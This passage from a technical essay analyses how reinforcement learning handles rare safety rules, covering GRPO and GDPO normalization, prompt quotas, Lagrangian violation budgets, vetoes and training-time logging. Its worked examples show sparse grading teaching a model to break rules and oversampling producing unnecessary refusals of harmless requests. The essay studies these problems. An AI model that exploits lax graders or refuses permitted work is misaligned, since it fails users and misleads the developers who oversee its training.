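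It is harder to establish whether the artificial threats also help screeners find real ones. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose at airports that adopted the system compared with airports that had not, and screeners said it made the work more engaging. But the performance data are classified, and real threats vary far more than T's and O's. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did no better than having two people read each image.

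Training on frequent targets can also leave people too ready to report one. Madhavan and colleagues trained students on bags that contained a weapon 100, 50 or 20 percent of the time, then tested them on new kinds of weapons in 20 percent of bags. The false-alarm rates in the test were 42, 19 and 2 percent, respectively. The students who had seen a weapon in every bag also found more of the new weapons.

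In that experiment, groups that saw a larger share of bags with weapons also saw more weapons in total. Madhavan and colleagues then showed every group exactly 100 weapons. The share no longer affected how many new weapons the students found, but training with a weapon in every bag still raised false alarms. Recognizing a target may therefore depend on the number of examples, while readiness to report one may depend on their share. A developer who oversamples dangerous prompts increases both the number and the share of those prompts.

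### Matching in doubtful cases

Michael Davison and Roger Tustin (1978) explained shifts in the criterion by combining signal detection with the generalized matching law. Suppose a pigeon pecks one key for "signal" and another for "no signal," and only correct answers can earn food. Let Y and N be the numbers of "signal" and "no signal" answers, and R_Y and R_N the rewards obtained for each. When a signal is present,

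Y / N = b · d · (R_Y / R_N)^a,

and when it is absent,

Y / N = b · (1/d) · (R_Y / R_N)^a.

The sensitivity a and the bias b are the same as in the generalized matching law. The new term d measures how easily the animal can tell the two situations apart. If it can't tell them apart at all, d is 1 and the equation reduces to that law.

The table uses a = 0.8 and b = 1. It compares equal rewards with a case where "signal" earns one reward for every twenty that "no signal" earns.

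| Difficulty | Missed, equal rewards | Missed, 1 to 20 | False alarms, equal rewards | False alarms, 1 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No visible difference (d = 1) | 50% | 92% | 50% | 8% |
| Hard (d = 10) | 9% | 52% | 9% | 0.9% |
| Easy (d = 1,000) | 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |

The reward ratio hardly affects clear cases but decides most of the doubtful ones.

The bias can also reinforce itself, because a missed signal earns nothing, so answering "signal" is rewarded even less often. Suppose signals appear on 5 percent of trials, every correct answer earns a reward, and the task is hard. If the animal found every signal, the ratio of "signal" rewards to "no signal" rewards would be 1 to 19, and the formula would give a miss rate of about 51 percent. Those misses would lower the ratio further, raising the miss rate until it settled at 78 percent.

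Some bias is sensible when one answer is usually right. In *Reconciling Signal-Detection Models of Criterion Learning with the Generalized Matching Law*, Koß, de la Cuesta-Ferrer and colleagues (2024) derive the distribution of evidence that the formula implies. With that distribution, an animal that maximized its correct answers in this example would still miss 43 percent of the signals. If a miss is much worse than a false alarm, as when the signal is a bomb, even 43 percent is far too many.

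How often a stimulus appears and how often it earns a reward usually vary together, but Dianne McCarthy and Davison varied them separately in a 1979 study of pigeons. When they held the ratio of rewards fixed and changed how often each stimulus appeared, the pigeons' bias stayed the same. When they changed the rewards and held the stimuli fixed, the bias changed with the rewards. *Stimulus prior and reward probability differentially affect response bias* likewise found that reward ratios affected rats' bias more than stimulus frequency did.

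People may differ. Koß and colleagues note that human observers adjust their criterion too little when rewards are unequal, but come closer to the best one when stimulus frequency changes. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* also found that prevalence affected human searches more than reward did, though unequal rewards improved detection of rare targets.

For a language model, a doubtful case is a group of prompts that it can't tell apart. Suppose one in twenty of these prompts is dangerous, complying with a harmless one earns a reward of 1, and refusing a dangerous one earns r. Complying then averages 0.95 and refusing averages r/20, so refusing is the better policy only if r exceeds 19. Training would lead the model to respond the same way to every prompt in the group, whereas a pigeon would mix the two responses. This comparison doesn't apply to dangerous prompts that the model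 recognizes easily.

A shift in the criterion would explain why the Carnegie Mellon models trained on more harmful prompts resisted tricks better but also refused more harmless requests. The refusal rates alone don't rule out a change in how well the models told harmful requests from harmless ones.

### Learning about rare outcomes from experience

Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev (2004) studied how people judge rare outcomes they discover for themselves. They gave 100 students choices between two options. Half the students read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The others clicked two buttons to draw sample outcomes for as long as they liked, then made one choice that counted.

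In one problem, students chose between losing 3 for certain and a 10 percent chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Of those who read the probabilities, 36 percent took the gamble, compared with 72 percent of those who sampled the outcomes. When the same numbers were gains, 48 percent of the readers and 20 percent of the samplers took the gamble. In both cases the samplers acted as if the rare outcome mattered less than it did to the readers.

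Students typically drew only about 15 samples, seven or eight per option. Seven draws miss a 10 percent outcome 48 percent of the time and a 2.5 percent outcome 84 percent of the time. Craig Fox and Liat Hadar argued in 2006 that this sampling error explained the result. When they replaced the true probabilities with the frequencies each student had seen, a standard theory of choice from descriptions fitted the choices well.

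Christoph Ungemach, Nick Chater and Neil Stewart tested this explanation in 2009 by having people draw 40 samples from each option, with every outcome appearing exactly as often as its probability implied. The gap between choices from experience and choices from description shrank but did not disappear. People also underweight rare outcomes when they make hundreds of choices and see the result of each. Erev and others think people rely on a few remembered outcomes even when they have seen many.

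Sampling error also affects training. If a shortcut causes a disaster once in 5,000 uses and a training run uses it 2,000 times, there is a 67 percent chance that the run will contain no disaster, in which case the policy will learn that the shortcut is safe. People's reliance on a few memories has no counterpart in plain policy-gradient training, where a rare outcome has its full weight in the average update.

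### Frequent mild penalties and rare severe ones

Erev applied these findings to safety rules. Suppose breaking a rule saves a worker 1 unit of effort. One employer fines workers 100 units for 2 percent of violations, and another fines them 4 units for half of violations. The average fine per violation is 2 units in both cases, which is more than the worker saves. Under the rare, large fines, a worker who judges by five remembered violations would recall no fine 90 percent of the time and keep breaking the rule. Under the frequent, small fines, the violations would seem worthwhile only if at most one of the five had brought a fine, which happens 19 percent of the time.

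Erev and Dotan Rodensky tried mild enforcement in Israeli factories. Supervisors spoke to workers whenever they saw them without the required protective equipment, and its use rose sharply and stayed high. Erev and colleagues (2010) studied cheating in university exams, where proctors normally spent part of the exam drawing a seating map that could serve as evidence in a disciplinary case. When proctors postponed the map and could watch the students instead, students reported less cheating. Severe punishment requires proof, and gathering it can leave less time to stop violations.

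GRPO can produce a similar result for a different reason. Suppose breaking a rule earns an answer 1 extra point, and a grader catches violations at random under the same two policies. In plain policy-gradient training, both policies discourage violations equally, because a violation loses 1 point on average. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes most of the effect of a penalty's size.

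When eight answers in a group of sixteen break the rule, the severe policy penalizes none of them in 85 percent of groups, and the advantages of the eight violations then add up to +8. If the grader catches one, the sum is only −1.9, and raising the penalty from 100 to 1,000 would lower it only to −2.05. Over many groups, the sum averages about +6.5 under the severe policy and −2.6 under the mild one, so the severe policy teaches the model to break the rule.

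If only one answer in the group breaks the rule, the size of the penalty doesn't matter. The violation gets an advantage of +3.87 when the grader misses it and −3.87 when the grader catches it, so on average training discourages such violations only if the grader catches more than half of them.

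## A safety rule tested once in a thousand episodes: the remedies compared

Suppose a company trains an assistant for 500 steps on batches of 512 prompts, sampling eight answers to each prompt. One prompt in 1,000 asks for something dangerous, and each refusal earns a safety reward of 1. On all other prompts, the assistant can earn a yes-or-no helpfulness reward. At the start, it earns each reward half the time when it is available.

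A random batch of 512 prompts has about a 60 percent chance (0.999^512) of containing no dangerous prompt. Raising the weight on the safety reward has no effect in those batches, because they contain no safety reward. The whole run contains only about 256 dangerous prompts, and they become less useful as the assistant improves. Once it refuses 99 percent of the time, only 8 percent of the rollout groups for dangerous prompts contain both a refusal and a failure. That leaves about one useful group in every 25 batches.

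### A larger weight

Safety would need a weight of about 1,000 to affect the policy as much as helpfulness does on average. Under GRPO, this weight cancels out because safety is the only reward that varies within the groups that test the safety rule. GDPO applies weights after normalizing each reward, so the weight still has an effect.

However, the effect comes in bursts. In a batch with one dangerous prompt, the eight answers to that prompt would supply over 99.9 percent of the sum of the squared advantages. GDPO's rescaling across the batch would divide all the other advantages by about 44. The assistant would learn very little about helpfulness from that batch, and accidental features of those eight answers would shape most of the update.

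A large penalty also can't guarantee that the assistant will follow the rule. *SARC* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, argues that a large enough reward for a violation can outweigh any finite penalty, and that raising the penalty far enough makes training numerically unstable. It recommends enforcing hard rules in the software around the agent instead of in the reward.

### Density correction and its opposite

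Density correction sets safety's weight by formula. If helpfulness varies in about 1,000 times as many groups as safety, the weight is √1,000, or about 32. Zheng and colleagues recalculate the weight for every batch, so in a batch with one active safety group it would be about √512, or 23. Their cap reduces both weights to 5, which leaves safety's average push at about 0.5 percent of helpfulness's.

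The cap is there because a weight of 23 would let one group supply half of a batch's advantage energy. Zheng and colleagues did not test the method on a rule that rarely applies.

In *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, Wang and colleagues recommend the opposite treatment for a reward that the model nearly always earns. They multiply its weight by

(1 − s)^γ,

where s is the batch's average reward as a share of the maximum, and γ sets the strength of the correction. Leaving rarity aside, suppose the assistant refuses 99 percent of dangerous requests and earns the helpfulness reward half the time. Density correction gives safety 3.6 times the weight of helpfulness. With γ = 0.75, Wang and colleagues' formula gives it about one-twentieth of the weight of helpfulness.

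They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems concisely, with three runs per method. Compared with GDPO, the formula with γ = 0.75 raised the average correctness reward from 0.448 to 0.533 but lowered the length reward from 0.997 to 0.923. In another set of experiments, where each model came from a single run, it improved accuracy in 12 of 15 comparisons, but more answers exceeded the length limit in 10 of them.

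Reducing the weight is probably a good trade for a length limit, because a slightly long correct answer does little harm. It also makes sense when the remaining failures are mostly grading errors. When Wang and colleagues set 30 percent of the length rewards to zero at random, correctness fell by 5.9 points under GDPO and by 2.1 points under their method, though again with one run each. Density correction is the better choice when the check is exact and the remaining failures matter.

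A safety rule usually belongs in the second category, and reducing its weight carries a particular risk. Wang and colleagues point out that their method does nothing to preserve an objective the model has already learned. Write g₁ for the safety gradient, g₂ for the helpfulness gradient, and w₁ and w₂ for their weights. A small step improves safety only if

w₁ |g₁|² + w₂ g₁ · g₂ > 0.

If the two gradients are equally long and have a cosine similarity of −0.1, safety needs at least a tenth of helpfulness's weight to keep refusals from declining. At a 99 percent refusal rate, it has only a twentieth. Its weight rises as refusals decline, and in this simple case the decline stops at a refusal rate of about 97.7 percent. The assistant would then comply with more than twice as many dangerous requests as before.

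The formula can also fail before the assistant has learned anything, because it averages the reward over all prompts. If each harmless prompt counts as a safety success, a batch with one dangerous prompt has an average safety reward of at least 0.998 even if the assistant never refuses, and the formula treats the rule as nearly mastered. A developer who uses this method should average only over the prompts to which the rule applies.

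### A quota of dangerous prompts

A developer can avoid empty batches by setting a quota of dangerous prompts for each batch. If the quota is 5 percent, every batch has about 26 of them. The quota also covers more kinds of danger. A type of request that makes up 1 percent of the dangerous prompts would appear two or three times on average in the original run, with an 8 percent chance of not appearing at all. With the quota, it would appear about 128 times.

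The next table compares the remedies so far, ignoring GDPO's rescaling across the batch. The last column shows the average safety push divided by its random error, scaled so that the original run equals 1.

| Remedy | Batches with no dangerous prompt | Weight on safety | Safety push relative to helpfulness | Push relative to random error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 1 | 0.1% | 1 |
| Larger weight | 60% | 1,000 | 100% | 1 |
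| Density correction, no cap | 60% | 32 | 3% | 1 |
| Density correction, cap of 5 | 60% | 5 | 0.5% | 1 |
| 5% quota | none | 1 | 5% | 7 |
| 5% quota and density correction | none | 4.4 | 23% | 7 |
| 5% quota and importance weights | none | 0.02 | 0.1% | 7 |

Only the quota improves the ratio of push to error, because it adds examples. It also lowers the density-correction weight to 4.4, just below the cap.

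The importance weights in the last row undo the change in balance that the quota causes. Each prompt's weight is its true probability divided by its sampling probability in training. For dangerous prompts this is 0.001/0.05, or 0.02, and for harmless ones it is about 1.05. The average update is then the same as in the original run, but the safety part has about a seventh of the random error. The developer has to apply these weights after GRPO's normalization, which would otherwise cancel them.

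*FIRE* (2022) uses this method to train a program that decides where to run computing tasks when servers occasionally fail. The simulator produces failures more often than they really occur, and the program multiplies each resulting update by the importance weight. This suits a developer who wants to optimize for the true frequencies and costs. A company that wants more emphasis on safety than its data provide would omit the weights or use ones closer to 1.

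Without them, the assistant may apply the rule too widely. Suppose one in 20 prompts in some group is dangerous, the assistant can't tell which, and a correct refusal earns the same reward as a helpful answer. With the original data, complying is the better policy. The quota multiplies the odds of danger by about 53, so 73 percent of these prompts are dangerous in training and refusing becomes the better policy. After release, the assistant would refuse 19 harmless requests from this group for every dangerous one.

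The Carnegie Mellon models that saw more harmful prompts refused more harmless requests, though they also saw fewer harmless prompts. A developer can reduce these refusals by also oversampling harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. In this example, oversampling them by the same factor would restore the original ratio of harmful to harmless prompts among those that look dangerous.

A quota also requires enough dangerous prompts to fill it. At 26 per batch, the run uses 12,800 of them, as many as the company would find in 12.8 million ordinary prompts. If the company has only 1,000 dangerous prompts, each must appear about 13 times, and the assistant may learn to recognize those prompts instead of the danger.

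### Replay and the search for failures

Even with the quota, only about two of the 26 dangerous prompts in each batch give a safety signal once the assistant refuses 99 percent of the time. A developer can get more signal from the same number of prompts by choosing ones on which the assistant still sometimes fails. Replay stores prompts that led to failures and reuses them with new answers, while adversarial search looks for new prompts that cause failures.

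In *Safety as a Budget*, Han (2026) selected prompts this way to train a 2-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. The starting model gave four answers to each of 598 harmful requests. Han kept the 130 requests that drew at least one harmful and one harmless answer, and used 120 of them in training. The other 468 would probably have produced few useful groups at first.

But this selection discards requests that the model answered harmfully all four times, and these may be the most important ones. Reinforcement learning can do little with them until the model sometimes refuses, so a developer could first teach refusals with written examples. The selection can also go out of date, because a prompt that gets a mix of refusals and harmful answers from the starting model may no longer do so after training.

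Replay did not stop Lipton and colleagues' game-playing agent from repeating its catastrophic mistakes. This result may not apply to language models, because the agent learned from stored actions, whereas a language model would write new answers to the stored prompts.

Search also helps measure how often a trained assistant fails. If one prompt in a thousand is dangerous and the assistant complies with 1 percent of those, it fails on one prompt in 100,000. Estimating that rate to within about 10 percent would take some 10 million random prompts. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) trains a second program to produce situations that lead to failure, then uses importance weights to calculate how often such failures would occur naturally. On a simulated control task, this was more accurate than several existing methods.

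The estimate can be too low if the search misses a whole type of failure. Corso and colleagues combine several search distributions to reduce this risk. In training, the search may also find strange prompts that no user would write, so the assistant improves on those instead of on realistic ones.

### A budget for violations

Constrained reinforcement learning lets a developer specify an acceptable rate of violations instead of a weight. The best-known application to language models is Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues published in 2023. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes its basic form, in which one model scores helpfulness, r, and another scores harm, c. Training maximizes average helpfulness while keeping average harm at or below a limit d.

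The Lagrangian method turns this into a reward of r − λc, where λ is a weight called the Lagrange multiplier. After each batch the multiplier changes by

λ ← max(0, λ + η(measured harm − d)),

where η sets the speed. The penalty grows while harm exceeds the limit and shrinks when harm falls below it. A developer who guessed the right fixed weight would reach the same policy. The multiplier saves the guesswork, as *SafeDojo* (2026) argues in using one to train robots.

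COVER, which also raises weights during training, responds to covariance, while a Lagrange multiplier responds to the violation rate itself.

GRPO can cancel the effect of the multiplier λ. If a harmful answer loses p from its base reward and another λp as the penalty, its total reward is 1 − (1 + λ)p. The standard deviation of the rewards contains the same factor 1 + λ, so dividing by it removes the factor. In Han's experiments, the multiplier rose above 3 without reducing harm. The harm rate on test prompts was 10.2 percent, compared with 8.9 percent for ordinary GRPO.

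Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, describe a related problem that arises with several rules. If the penalties are added together before normalization, each rule's effective weight is proportional to its multiplier times its penalty's standard deviation within the group. If four of eight answers break one rule and one answer breaks another, equal multipliers give the second rule about two-thirds of the first rule's effective weight. Changing one multiplier also changes the effective weights of the other rules. Girgis and colleagues avoid this by normalizing the reward and each penalty separately, as GDPO does. They report that this kept violations closer to their limits in a grid world, a driving simulation and mathematics problems.

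With separate normalization, Han still found only a small benefit, and traced the problem to the automatic scorer. Han had set limits of 10 percent on both harmful answers and unnecessary refusals. The scorer measured an 18 percent refusal rate on harmless prompts when the true rate was 2 percent, an error of 16 points. The multiplier on the refusal penalty stops changing when the measured rate equals the limit. With that error, the true rate would have to be −6 percent, which is impossible, so the penalty kept growing and worked against the safety rule.

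Han then corrected the scorer's averages, using about 200 labeled answers for each question that the scorer had to judge.

| Training method, mean of three runs | Harmful answers | Unnecessary refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| Budgets, uncorrected scorer | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| Budgets, corrected scorer | 4.8% | 4.0% |

The figures for harmful answers come from about 1,000 test prompts, and harm was lower than with ordinary GRPO in every run. The figures for unnecessary refusals come from only 100 harmless prompts that look risky, so the increase is uncertain. On a broader set of 400 harmless requests, the refusal rate was at most 2 percent. The limits apply to training prompts, and a stricter limit does not guarantee an equally low rate on other prompts. In a related test, lowering the limit on harm from 10 to 5 percent reduced harm on new prompts only from 7.6 to 6.5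 percent.

More than a third of Han's training prompts were harmful. When only one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, the multiplier's effect depends heavily on how the developer calculates the violation rate. If the developer divides violations by all answers, the rate can never exceed 0.1 percent, so a 5 percent limit always appears to be met and the multiplier stays at zero. If the developer averages over dangerous prompts but records a zero for batches without any, the reported rate is 40 percent of the true one, and the multiplier would settle where the assistant complies with 12.5 percent of dangerous requests.

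The multiplier should therefore change only when a batch contains dangerous prompts. But an assistant that fails on 1 percent of those prompts produces only one violation in about 24 batches, which is too few to adjust the multiplier regularly. The 5 percent quota would raise this to about two violations per batch. A limit of zero violations would not help, because the multiplier could then rise but never fall.

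### Paying for helpfulness only if the answer is safe

The discussion so far has applied only the safety reward to dangerous prompts. In many training runs, a helpfulness reward also scores those answers, and an automatic grader may give a detailed answer to a dangerous request a high score. A conditional reward removes this conflict by rewarding helpfulness only if the answer is safe.

OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a reward of this kind. One model scores safety and another scores helpfulness, both between 0 and 1, and the two scores are multiplied. A clearly unsafe answer therefore earns nothing however helpful it is, and a safe but unhelpful answer earns little. The table shows the reward for three invented answers to a dangerous request.

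| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Sum, with safety at half weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Safe alternative | 1 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

Giving full instructions earns more than a bare refusal under the sum but earns the least under the product, which also gives the assistant a reason to offer something better than a refusal.

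The best evidence that conditions work better than weights comes from mathematics. When Liu and colleagues rewarded brevity only in correct answers, their GDPO-trained model became more accurate on AIME problems than it was before training, which lower weights had not achieved. The condition was less useful with ordinary GRPO, where AIME accuracy rose from 50.2 to 53.3 percent, still below the 55.4 percent before training, and over-length answers rose from 2.1 to 29.2 percent.

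A badly designed condition can introduce new incentives. *AUDITPLAN* (2026) has the model write a plan that identifies the threat before it answers. A safe answer earns +2 with a correct plan but −0.5 with a wrong one, so the model can't do well by refusing everything. But an unsafe answer with a wrong plan earns 0 in this part of the reward. A model that has misjudged the threat would score half a point higher by answering unsafely, unless separate safety rewards outweigh the difference.

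In the running example, a condition would stop the helpfulness reward from favoring dangerous answers, but 60 percent of batches would still contain no dangerous prompts. The condition would also give no signal when all eight answers are unsafe, because each earns zero.

### Safety as one reward or as a veto

A veto goes further than a condition by giving every violation a fixed penalty, whatever else the answer achieved. Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, compared a veto with GDPO's way of combining rewards. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model to talk with a simulated dementia patient, and a separate model checked each conversation for violations such as endorsing something unsafe. Under the veto, a conversation with a violation got a fixed negative advantage instead of the one it would have earned.

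They also tested two other changes. One rewarded each turn for reducing the patient's distress or resistance, much like a potential-based shaping bonus. The other ranked conversations within a group instead of dividing by the standard deviation.

| Training method | Care quality (0 to 1) | Conversations with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| GDPO | 0.74 | 7.6% |
| GDPO and veto | 0.72 | 2.8% |
| Turn rewards and ranking | 0.82 | 6.8% |
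| Turn rewards, ranking and veto | 0.82 | 2.1% |

The veto cut violations by about two-thirds in both comparisons, with little or no loss of quality. This is the most direct evidence that a veto protects a safety rule better than treating the rule as one of several rewards. It comes from one simulated task with 200 test scenarios, and a language model judged the results. Violations were also common at the start, at 22 percent, so the experiment doesn't show how well a veto would work when the danger is rare.

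The fixed penalty must be larger in magnitude than the most negative advantage a safe conversation can get. Song and colleagues' method adds up five ranks between −1 and 1, so the advantage can be as low as −5. With a smaller penalty, a violation could still score better than a clumsy but safe conversation.

False alarms are a greater problem when the danger is rare. Suppose the safety judge wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless answers. With eight answers to each of 1,000 prompts, it would veto about 80 harmless answers. If the assistant refuses half the time on the one dangerous prompt, the judge would veto only four dangerous answers, so about 95 percent of its vetoes would be mistakes. The assistant would learn to avoid whatever triggers these false alarms. Han's scorer largely avoids this problem by checking for harmful help only on prompts that the data already mark as harmful.

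A large weight on safety can approximate a veto while still letting other goals influence the policy. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) gives safety the dominant weight and subtracts a penalty for refusing harmless requests. It also uses an efficiency reward borrowed from earlier systems, but keeps its weight small because the reward had discouraged the model from asking clarifying questions in risky situations.

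### Training specialists and merging them

All these methods train one model on every objective at once. *SMOPD* (Wang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a separate specialist for each reward and then combines them. For tool calling, it trains two specialists from the same starting model, one with 90 percent of the reward weight on accuracy and the other with 90 percent on format.

A third copy, the student, then learns from both specialists by distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's probabilities. The student writes its own answers, and at each token the method moves it toward the average of the two specialists' next-token probabilities. The student also continues to train on both rewards with equal weights under GDPO.

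With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, format compliance on 80 test prompts was 8.8 percent under ordinary GDPO and 97.5 percent for the student. The format specialist matched the student's compliance and was slightly more accurate, so a larger weight on format was enough to explain the gain. Merging did help on a separate tool-use test, where the student scored 87.1 percent and the format specialist 80.2 percent.

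The low starting figure for GDPO also warrants caution, because Liu and colleagues report 81 percent for a model of the same size and Zheng and colleagues report 97 percent, though on different tests. With a 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO alone reached 97.5 percent, and the specialists did not improve format.

Wang, Bao and colleagues also trained specialists for helpfulness and harmlessness, and scored them with reward models. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the student scored 5.65 overall, compared with 5.50 for GDPO and 5.50 and 5.52 for the two specialists. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, both specialists did worse than GDPO. The student reached GDPO's level, but another method, which discards answers on which the rewards disagree, scored slightly higher.

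In the running example, a safety specialist could train mostly on dangerous prompts without disturbing the main run. Merging the specialists into one student model could then undo much of that training. Suppose the safety specialist refuses a request 99 percent of the time and the helpfulness specialist refuses it 10 percent of the time. If the first word determines whether an answer is a refusal, a student trained on their average learns to refuse about 55 percent of the time. To avoid this, the developer could have the student imitate only the safety specialist on dangerous prompts. The merging stage would still need a quota of dangerous prompts, because otherwise they would make up only one in 1,000.

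### What to record during training

A quota is the only one of these remedies that reliably puts dangerous prompts into every batch, and most of the others work better with one. The developer also needs to know whether the rule is giving a signal and whether the assistant applies it too widely. The average safety reward over the whole batch can't show either, so the developer should record the following for each reward.

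| Quantity | Problem it can expose |
|---|---|
| Number of prompts to which the reward applies, and steps since the last one | Long periods without any training on the rule |
| Success rate on those prompts only | Failures hidden by thousands of irrelevant prompts |
| Groups with all successes, all failures and a mixture, counted separately | A mastered rule and a never-learned one both giving no signal |
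| Weight or multiplier, and how often it reaches its cap | A correction too weak to achieve its purpose |
| Share of the advantage energy, and length of the gradient | One reward or one prompt dominating an update |
| Covariance with the combined score on those prompts | Other rewards pushing against the rule |
| Automatic scores compared with a sample of human labels | A biased scorer that misdirects a budget or veto |
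| Success on harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones | Unnecessary refusals |

For a rare rule, figures from a single batch are too noisy to use. At the original frequency, the assistant writes about four answers to dangerous prompts per batch, and even 100 batches contain only about 50 such prompts. A fixed test set of several thousand dangerous prompts, kept out of training, would let the developer detect a fall in the refusal rate from 99 to 98 percent at each checkpoint.
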